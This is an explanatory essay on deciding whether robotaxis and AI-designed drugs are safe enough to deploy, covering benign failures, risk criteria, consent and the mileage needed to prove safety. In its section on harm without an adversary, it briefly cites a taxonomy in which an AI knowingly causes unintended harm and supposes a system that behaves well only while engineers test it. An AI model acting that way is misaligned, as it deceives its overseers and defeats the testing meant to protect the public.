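# Judging whether self-driving cars and AI-designed medicines are safe enough to deploy

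## What a benign failure is and what exactly is deployed

Self-driving cars and medicines designed with artificial intelligence (AI) rely on machine predictions that can lead to physical injury, even when nobody intends harm. In a driverless taxi, software trained on large amounts of driving data interprets the road and steers. In an AI-designed medicine, machine learning helped chemists choose the drug's target in the body, the molecule itself, or both, and the patient takes an ordinary pill or injection. Before release, someone, usually a company and then a regulator, has to decide whether the risk is small enough, and then revisit that decision as reports of harm come in.

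Driverless taxis already carry the public. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, sold more than 500,000 rides a week in 2026 and operated in 15 markets by early December, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Tesla, Zoox and Motional were expanding too. But no drug widely described as AI-designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in autumn 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, whose entries were last checked on November 18. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. A decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

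### Harm without an adversary

A benign failure is a harmful error that occurs without hostile intent by the system, its maker or its user. The outcome can still be fatal, since "benign" describes only the cause. The term is not standard. Most writers say "accidents" or "unintended failures", and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts AI risks by cause, uses "unintentional".

The closest match to a benign failure in the technical literature is the "mistake" defined in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). These researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, sort harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to do damage. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake has no adversary, and the system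 doesn't know that its outputs will lead to harm. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They also set apart structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations or systems when no single one is at fault.

Sabotage can produce the same crash as a benign failure. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) recounts how researchers made vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. A car that runs a stop sign because of such stickers has been attacked, while a car that runs it because snow covers the sign has failed benignly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns accidental behavior to the safety profession and deliberate attacks to the security profession. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can estimate how often snow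 covers signs and test for it, whereas an attacker changes tactics when the defense improves.

Shah and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk from mistakes, so they leave mistakes out of their paper. That conclusion does not apply directly to cars and medicines, because the paper covers only harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. A defect that kills a few dozen passengers or patients is far smaller than that.

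*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for failures that happen although the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. The definition of benign failure is wider because it excludes only failures caused by hostility. If a company rushes out an update after too little testing and a crash results, the crash is a benign failure because the company did not mean to hurt anyone, though a court may still hold it liable. Honest errors by users also count, and *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) advises developers to plan for accidental misuse as well as malicious misuse. For example, a patient may take a double dose by mistake, or a passenger may not quite shut a car door. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* records that in February 2023 a Waymo car with a door ajar stopped in a San Francisco street and held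 up the traffic behind it.

A system that aims at slightly the wrong thing is harder to classify. Suppose training rewarded a driving program too strongly for short trips, so it passes cyclists too closely. Arnold and Toner would call this a failure of specification, meaning that the system works toward something subtly different from what its designer wanted, and they count such failures as accidents. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" broadly enough to include even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, so some of these cases would fall under misalignment. For a release decision, it seems sensible to treat the cyclist case as benign, since the program does nothing to conceal the fault and a track test with bicycles would reveal it. The methods for cars and medicines would not be enough for a system that behaved well only while engineers were testing it.

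*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that almost any harm can be described as unintended afterwards unless someone fixes the intention independently of the outcome. The remedy is to write down, before release, what the product should do and under which conditions.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents it examined. The sample is small, old and limited to cases that happened to attract notice, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI failures today. It does suggest that benign failures were already a substantial part of the problem.

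### What a driverless car is

Engineers describe driving automation using the six levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is a professional association of engineers, and its definitions are voluntary and impose no safety requirements.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who responds when the system cannot go on |
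|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human, with help in steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Human supervises while the system steers and sets speed | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System, within stated conditions | Human, on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, within stated conditions | System |
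| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System |

A level describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of how well the human fills it. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Crashes at levels 1 to 3 therefore always raise the question of whether a person should have stepped in. The discussion here covers only levels 4 and 5, where that question does not arise. It uses the term automated driving system (ADS) to mean hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, without a human ready to take over. SAE International's definition is broader and also includes level 3.

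When a level 4 system fails, it has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a safe place. Stopping can also be dangerous. The IEEE Spectrum article, by a former senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes stopped robotaxis that blocked intersections and kept out emergency vehicles. In one case, about 20 cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, lost contact with their remote-operations center and trapped another driver in the jam. A car with nobody at the wheel may still depend on people in an office. The 2021 revision of the levels added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" for such work, which SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) presents as one of the more important changes.

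The "stated conditions" of level 4 are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which the makers mean the system to operate. Waymo's domain varies by city. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but used freeways in only five. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Rides on surface streets continued. A regulator can thus shrink the domain and leave the rest of the service running, even for a company that claims far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

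A map of the domain can't show everything the car will meet there, because conditions change. A construction crew can close a lane overnight, and a street in the service area can flood. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

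### How a medicine reaches the market

A drug begins with a target, usually a protein in the body that plays a part in the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, and test it in cells and animals before any human takes it. Three phases of human trials follow. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's figures for drugs in general:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. About 70 percent of drugs move on.
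- Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works and for side effects. About 33 percent move on.
- Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and compares the drug with the alternative. About 25 to 30 percent move on.

Multiplied together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Many of the others drop out because they do not work well enough or because the money runs out, so the failure rate does not measure how many dangerous drugs the trials stopped. After phase 3, the company applies for approval, and sales can begin only after the FDA has reviewed the evidence. Companies and regulators then collect and analyze reports of harm, which is called pharmacovigilance.

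Developers use machine learning near the start of this path, but at different steps for different drugs. Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to find the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. The first patient in its phase 3 trial took the drug in September 2026. Zasocitinib acts on an already known protein. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, which is one reason the label "AI-designed" is disputed. Generate Biomedicines says that it used AI to make an asthma antibody bind its target more tightly and last longer in the body. In all three cases, the AI's design work ended before the first volunteer received a dose.

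A drug based on a wrong prediction must therefore pass a long series of checks before it can reach a pharmacy. If the software misjudges how strongly a molecule binds, laboratory tests can reveal the error. If it misses a common toxic effect, tests in animals or phase 1 volunteers are likely to reveal it. AIAIAI.FYI notes one earlier AI candidate that its developer dropped in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a. However, the people in the trials bear the risk that the prediction is wrong, and a phase 3 trial of 3,000 people can miss an effect that occurs in one patient in many thousands.

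A self-driving car acts directly on its software's predictions, with no check in between. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across oncoming traffic. Halfway through, its software predicted that an approaching Toyota Prius would turn, and the robotaxi braked to a stop in the intersection. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, that turn was physically impossible at the Prius's speed. The Prius continued straight and hit the robotaxi, and people in both cars were hurt.

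Car companies also test before release, in simulation and on real roads. But these tests can only sample the predictions a driving program will make, because it makes new ones all the time about scenes that nobody has staged for it. A drug comes from a small number of predictions that a computer made once, and trials can examine the resulting molecule directly.

### Instances and shared faults

An instance is one deployed case of a product, such as one car running the shared software or one patient taking the shared molecule. Waymo has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The cars encounter different streets, light and driving by other people. A self-driving car can behave quite differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.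 Patients taking the same medicine differ in age, genes, liver function and the other drugs they take.

A shared fault is a defect present in every instance because all of them run the same software or contain the same molecule. A broken sensor on one car or a contaminated batch of pills is not a shared fault. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on US Route 101. Three human drivers would have judged the closure separately, and one of them might have stopped. Identical programs given nearly identical input tend to make the same error.

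A shared fault usually does no harm, because it needs a trigger. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the correct readings from its laser sensor. Any other car with that software would have had the same defect but would have passed ordinary buses safely. With a medicine, the trigger may be a rare gene or a second prescription, and the injury can look like an illness the patient would have had anyway.

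Once engineers understand a software fault, they can correct it across the fleet with one update, in principle overnight, but the fault may recur. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. The cars returned to freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports, and in November the DMV found that they were again driving into work zones despite the corrective measures.

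An update can also introduce a new fault. Arnold and Toner give the invented example of a taxi company whose engineers teach its cars to brake for human faces. The cars stop when the engineers step in front of them on a test range, so the company sends the update to the whole fleet. Then city buses appear with a singer's face on their sides, the taxis brake whenever they come near one, and thousands of collisions follow. The mechanism is plausible, so the miles a fleet drove on last year's software are only partial evidence that this year's software is safe.

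A medicine, by contrast, stays the same after approval, so every year of use adds to the evidence about the same molecule that the trial volunteers took. But if the molecule turns out to damage the heart, the maker cannot update it in patients who have already taken it, and changing its structure makes a new drug that must begin trials again. The maker and the regulator can change only the conditions of use, which are the closest thing a medicine has to an operational design domain. These are the dose, the warnings, the list of patients who should not take it, and, as a last resort, whether pharmacies may sell it.

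## Setting the level of acceptable risk

Even a well-tested driverless car or medicine will hurt some people. The risk that remains after all chosen safety measures is called the residual risk. Someone has to decide before the tests how much of it the public should bear, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can choose one that its product already meets.

### Five criteria

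Assessors can choose from five main criteria, and a product may pass one but fail another. A hypothetical fleet of robotaxis averages 25 mph and causes 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers on the same streets cause 1.1, and the city's buses are safer than either. The engineers know that the cars sometimes enter closed construction zones but have not fixed the fault. The company could easily afford an extra sensor that would prevent some of the deaths.

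| Criterion | Rule | Verdict on the imagined fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Cause less total harm than what the system replaces | Pass |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB) | Match the overall safety of the systems already in use | Pass against cars, fail against buses |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Keep reducing risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth | Fail until the company fits the sensor |
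| Absence of unreasonable risk | Leave no risk that society would judge unreasonable | Probably fail until the engineers fix the fault |
| Fixed ceiling, here 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Stay below a stated rate of harm | Fail, at 2.25 × 10⁻⁷ |

Positive risk balance is the common requirement that a driverless car be safer than a human driver. How strict it is depends on which human driver is used for comparison. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman objects to comparing a new robotaxi on good roads in mild weather with an average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) define the requirement more strictly: the driverless car must be safer than a state-of-the-art car driven by a person.

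GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good") comes from the railways. Its weakness is that it takes the existing system as the standard, however dangerous that system is. The assessor must also choose which existing system to compare against. Koopman points out that robotaxis as safe as human-driven cars would still be more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit, so a robotaxi service that replaces a bus line could make travel less safe. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry, calculates baseline rates from the national accident database, with separate rates for buses and coaches.

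ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British workplace-safety law. It requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. A maker of self-driving cars would therefore have to keep adopting such measures even after its cars became safer than human drivers. But ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous product would pass if every further improvement were extremely expensive. It also relies on cost estimates that usually come from the company. ALARP suits medicines less well than cars because a drug maker cannot add a safety device to a molecule and can change only the conditions of use.

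Car regulators mostly use the absence of unreasonable risk as their standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it in both the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles and a United Nations regulation on automated driving. Both take human driving as the baseline, and the review found it unclear how anything beyond net accident statistics could count in practice. Koopman criticizes US regulators for looking for a specific defect that a recall can fix. A car model that crashes more often than others stays on the road if nobody can find a particular reason. He imagines a city where most cars drive as well as an average 18-year-old. Engineers might find no single fault to repair, yet the streets could be more dangerous than today's, because most human drivers are older and safer.

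Engineers also need a measurable definition of "unreasonable." Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt, in which expert assessors judge people's driving and researchers turn those judgments into acceptable ranges. So far, a proof of concept covers only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a highway. The UK's "careful and competent" driver standard is similarly difficult to define in measurable terms.

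### The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

A fixed ceiling avoids arguments about the word "reasonable", but someone has to pick the number. The best-known one for driverless cars appears in a footnote to EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers bringing such vehicles to market could consider "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", or one death per 10 million hours. This figure is an example, not a legal limit, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules in March but did not change the footnote.

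Ten to the power of minus seven deaths per hour is one death in 10 million hours. Road-safety statistics usually count miles instead, so the conversion needs a speed. At an average of 25 mph:

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 25 miles per hour = 4 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile = 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles

The US rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The EU figure is about 36 percent of that, so a car that just met it would be almost three times as safe as average American driving. Potter reports a lower US rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, but the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below that year's full-year rate. The comparison with average American driving is rough because the US average includes freeways and country roads where a city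 taxi may never go.

Because the ceiling is set per hour, it allows more deaths per mile at lower speeds. It allows 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles at 50 mph, 1.1 (the current US average) at 9 mph, and 2 at 5 mph. This matters for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. The March 2026 amendment added technical requirements for valet parking, as a step toward approving such cars in unlimited numbers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had warned against judging valet parking by old national accident data that combine different kinds of vehicle.

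The ceiling also leaves out part of the rule it illustrates. The regulation directs manufacturers to consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. The JRC, the Commission's research service, says in its guidance that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from accident data alone. A manufacturer that only met the ceiling would match a historical average, and careful drivers are safer than that average.

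A fleet could also meet a limit on deaths while causing many serious injuries, such as broken legs. The JRC lists injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impacts as possible measures. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses several ceilings at once, for accidents, injuries and deaths, to constrain how the car drives. Its case study involves a jaywalking pedestrian and a car following close behind. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely, so the software has to compare a small chance of a death with a larger chance of a minor injury. In simulation, the driving was safer when the software took several levels of injury into account.

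### The argument for early release

If the ceiling is set well below the human rate, people keep dying in ordinary crashes while engineers work toward it. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, simulated American road deaths over several decades under two policies. One allowed driverless cars onto the market once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term, across hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. The difference sometimes reached hundreds of thousands of lives.

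An example shows where such a large gain comes from. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of all driving, where people would have caused 4,000 deaths. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 90 percent safer would save 3,600. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the later, better cars, and early release helps mainly if it makes them arrive sooner. In this example, each year sooner saves 3,600 lives.

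The argument therefore depends on how much the cars can learn only by carrying the public, and not from simulation or test drives with a human ready to take over. Kalra and Groves assumed that deployment speeds up improvement, which is plausible because a large fleet encounters rare situations sooner. But Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones shows that engineers can know about a fault for months without fixing it.

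More driving could also cancel out a small gain in safety. If the cars are 10 percent safer per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 12 percent more miles, deaths rise slightly, since 0.9 × 1.12 is about 1.01. Koopman therefore wants to count deaths per capita as well as per mile. One of his readers replied that the extra trips also have value, and that society already accepts some deaths for the sake of mobility by not imposing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways. This is a fair reply for people who could not travel before, but not for those who used to take a safer bus.

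A 10 percent advantage is also too small to confirm before release without an enormous number of miles, so a company that aims for "slightly better" may release a car that is slightly worse. The margin regulators ask for should cover the uncertainty in the measurement, and 10 percent probably does not. I don't think this means they should wait for near perfection.

### Harm that falls on one group

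Kalra and Groves count total deaths, and the positive risk balance criterion is also based on that total. Koopman argues that a lower total is necessary but not sufficient for a car to be safe enough. In a deliberately extreme thought experiment, he imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, each hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light.

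He expects the public to reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks they would be right. Human drivers now kill fewer than 10,000 pedestrians of all ages in a year, so the change would leave children far worse off. In a less extreme case, robotaxi passengers would never die but pedestrian deaths would triple from the 7,522 of 2022. Total road deaths per year would still fall to a little over half of today's, but people who could not afford the rides would bear more risk so that passengers could bear less.

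One complaint is about fairness, since the people who die are not the people the technology saves. A separate complaint is about conduct. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients still may not drive through red lights, and it is hard to see why a software company should be allowed to. Conduct also matters for a practical reason, whatever one's moral theory. Deaths are rare, so violations such as passing stopped school buses or ignoring red lights reveal a danger long before fatality statistics do.

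Koopman instead proposes several minimum conditions and requires a car to meet all of them, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. Among these conditions, the car must achieve a positive risk balance, avoid putting any identifiable group at substantially higher risk, obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, and do nothing for which a human driver could lose their license.

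The best reply to Koopman is that 30,000 people would die if regulators kept the cars off the road. Those people are as real as the children in the crosswalks, although nobody can name them in advance, and some of them would be children too. If regulators reject the cars no matter how many lives they would save overall, they accept those deaths to avoid a pattern that looks worse in the news. Koopman concedes in a footnote that saving lives overall is good, but he thinks society should begin with cars that meet all the conditions, even if they save somewhat fewer lives, and then work on saving more.

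That position is easier to defend for software than it appears in the thought experiment. If cars kill 10,000 people in exactly the same way, they share a fault with an obvious trigger. Engineers could work on the fault while regulators barred the cars from school zones, just as California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and most of the 30,000 lives would still be saved. Regulators will seldom face a choice between 10,000 deaths and 40,000 with no such restriction possible, but if they did, the case for 10,000 would be very strong.

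The condition about groups needs careful wording, because if analysts divide road users by age, location, vehicle and time of day, some group will appear worse off by chance alone. It makes sense to specify before release which groups matter, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and road workers, and how large an increase in risk would breach the condition.

### Patients who consent and bystanders who do not

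Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for a defined group of patients rather than setting one limit on deaths for all drugs, so the same side effect can be acceptable in one drug and disqualifying in another. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver damage in 5 of every 1,000 patients. Many patients would want it if it treated a cancer and prevented 50 deaths per 1,000, but a regulator would almost certainly refuse it as a treatment for psoriasis, which is rarely fatal. Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now before the FDA, must therefore meet a much stricter safety standard than rentosertib, whose patients have a lung disease that often kills within a few years.

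The person who risks harm from a medicine is usually the one who hopes to benefit from it. Researchers must explain the known risks to trial volunteers and obtain their consent, and volunteers may leave at any time. After approval, a patient can discuss the drug with a doctor and decline it. Consent is imperfect, since few patients can judge the evidence for themselves and parents decide for small children. But it gives regulators a reason to allow risks that they would not let a company impose on strangers.

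People on both sides of the driverless-car debate appeal to drug trials. In a December 2025 blog post, *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the cars to a treatment so effective that researchers stop the trial early and offer it to everyone. He also quotes someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. This writer adds that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse those deaths by saying that people would die of cancer anyway.

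The second argument is mostly wrong as a description of drug trials, and several of Schneier's readers said so. Patients often die in cancer trials, and researchers compare how many die with the drug and without it. The comparison group roughly measures how many "would have died anyway." If 100 of 1,000 patients die on the standard treatment, 80 deaths among 1,000 patients on the new drug are no reason to stop the trial, but 120 may well be.

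But the argument is partly right about who may make that excuse, and when. In a large drug trial, researchers choose the comparison in advance and assign patients to the two groups at random. An independent committee usually watches the results, and doctors report serious injuries individually even when the totals look good. A car company that compares its crash rate with an average for human drivers has done much less. Nobody assigned the streets or the passengers at random, and the company may have chosen the average after seeing its figures.

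The excuse also does not apply when the volunteers are healthy. One of Schneier's readers recalled a British trial in which half a dozen healthy young men suffered organ failure soon after an injection. The researchers stopped at once, without waiting for a statistical comparison, because the men's organs would not have failed otherwise. A pedestrian resembles both the cancer patient and the healthy volunteer. Like the patient, the pedestrian already faces a danger that the new product might reduce, which is being hit by a human driver. But the pedestrian never agreed to take part and does not get a ride in return.

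The lack of consent cannot rule out driverless cars altogether, since it would rule out human drivers too. No pedestrian consents to an 18-year-old's driving license. Governments issue the license on everyone's behalf, and they can do the same for software. The comparison with medicine does support a separate test for bystanders. A passenger may accept some extra risk for a cheaper or more convenient trip, but the risk to people outside the car should be no higher than it was before. Under that test, benefits to passengers cannot justify added risk to pedestrians, as Koopman's condition about groups also requires.

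### Limited, justified and open to revision

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on who may accept a risk for others. It considers robots that keep learning new skills after release, which pose a harder problem than cars whose software stays fixed between updates. It argues that nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, so designers should work out when the remaining failures are acceptable. Taking every available precaution is not enough, because those failures may still be too dangerous.

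They set three requirements for residual risk. First, it must be limited, meaning there are credible bounds on the harm the system can do. Probability and severity both matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether many small harms could add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are small and easy to repair, but a catastrophic failure is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. By this standard, a robotaxi that often stops out of excessive caution in an empty street could be acceptable, while a drug that rarely causes permanent heart damage would need a much stronger justification.

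The risk must also be justified. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish a technology that people accept from one whose risks are ethically acceptable. People may put up with a product because they lack information or alternatives. Designers therefore have to say who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or compensation. Bystanders to a robotaxi have little power to accept or refuse the risk unless a public authority acts for them.

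Finally, the judgment must stay open to revision. The paper gives the example of a playground that was safe when built but later burned children's skin because hotter summers heated the equipment. The requirements contain no numbers and no rule for settling conflicts between them, so they cannot replace a ceiling on risk or a comparison with human drivers. They are more useful for checking whether an assessor has left something out.

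Fleet growth is one reason to revise a limit that seemed reasonable at first. Under the EU's indicative figure, 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day could cause about one death every three years, while 100,000 could cause about 36 a year at the same rate. The JRC suggests that manufacturers raise their acceptance criteria over time, and notes that society tolerates crashes by driverless vehicles less readily than crashes by ordinary ones.

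## Calculating how much evidence a rare failure requires

A limit on deaths or injuries is useful only if someone can tell whether a product meets it. For rare harms, this takes far more testing than most people expect, because a harm that has not yet appeared may still appear later.

### The rule of three

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. The risk may still be above zero, since a rare harm can stay hidden by luck. To find out how large it could be, let p be the chance of liver failure in one patient. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and if the patients are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean result would be only 5 percent likely:

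(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that if no event occurs in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If a drug injures none of 3,000 patients, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the risk were higher than that, at least one injury would have occurred more than 95 percent of the time. A risk just under the bound remains possible, and it would injure almost 1,000 people if a million later took the drug.

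For cars, each mile can serve as a trial. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required distance grows to about 435 million miles.

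### Why small improvements take billions of miles

The 275 million figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. The report calculated the miles needed to answer each of three questions with 95 percent confidence, using human drivers' rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
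|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car's rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a rate takes so many miles because chance makes any count of deaths vary by roughly its square root. A fleet that should average 100 deaths over some distance will often have 90 or 110. The 95 percent margin of error on a count of x deaths is 1.96/√x of the count, so a margin of 20 percent requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Few people would approve a test that required 96 deaths, and a car twice as safe would have to drive twice as far to reach that count.

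To demonstrate an improvement, the test must also separate two rates that lie close together. If λ is the car's death rate per mile and h is the human rate, the distance is:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent. The 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent, so a car with the assumed advantage would pass the test four times out of five. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a car with that advantage would fail half the time. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the advantage roughly quadruples the distance. An advantage of 10 percent, the margin for early release in Kalra and Groves's simulations, would take about 51 billion miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock give 215 billion miles for an advantage of 5 percent.

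Demonstrating a large advantage takes far fewer miles. The formula above is unreliable for small counts, so this case needs an exact calculation. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would be enough to show that a car's death rate is below the human rate. A car that causes 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would pass that test about 87 percent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". Fleets have since grown. Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million miles a week, which would cover the 161 million miles for injuries in less than a year, the 275 million in 16 months, and the 11 billion in a little over 50 years. But Waymo drives these miles as a commercial service, with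 the public in and around the cars, so a company that has not yet released its car still can't collect them.

### What 271.3 million miles can show about deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver in the vehicle. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US rate for 2024, a fleet would be expected to have about 3.3 deaths over that distance. The chance of no deaths would be e^−3.3, or about 4 percent. Zero deaths would therefore be just enough, by the usual 5 percent standard, to conclude that Waymo's rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles.

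It would barely meet the 5 percent threshold, and a slightly different benchmark would change the result. The chance of zero deaths is slightly over 5 percent at the rate of 1.10 that NHTSA (2026) estimates for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, and about 6 percent at the 1.02 that Potter reports for the first half of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months, which puts the chance under 5 percent. The Council's rate is higher partly because the Council, a safety nonprofit, also counts deaths on private roads (Land Line, *Driving was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025*, 2026). The evidence is weak because the result can depend on whether those deaths are counted.

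The raw count includes one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot, was thrown in front of another car, and died in hospital, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). At a human-level rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of one death or fewer in 271.3 million miles is about 16 percent, so a single death makes the result inconclusive. Waymo says it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

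An analyst who leaves the motorcyclist out of Waymo's record because he hit the Waymo must also remove similar deaths from the human record, which includes people who ran into a careful driver. If such deaths made up half of the human total, the expected number of deaths would fall from 3.3 to 1.6, and a record of zero would be weaker evidence of safety because it would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time.

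Fault can also be hard to assign. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). This death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, which end in June and do not include Dallas. A Waymo may also contribute to a crash without being touched. In October 2025, one stopped in the right lane of a San Francisco freeway, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would have missed the crash even if the people in the pickup had died. The comparison includes only crashes with contact because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that nobody hit.

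Choosing a benchmark is also difficult. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the company advises against using the national average. Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that this average also reflects cars about 12 years old, which are much less safe than new ones like Waymo's, so the benchmark should be stricter.

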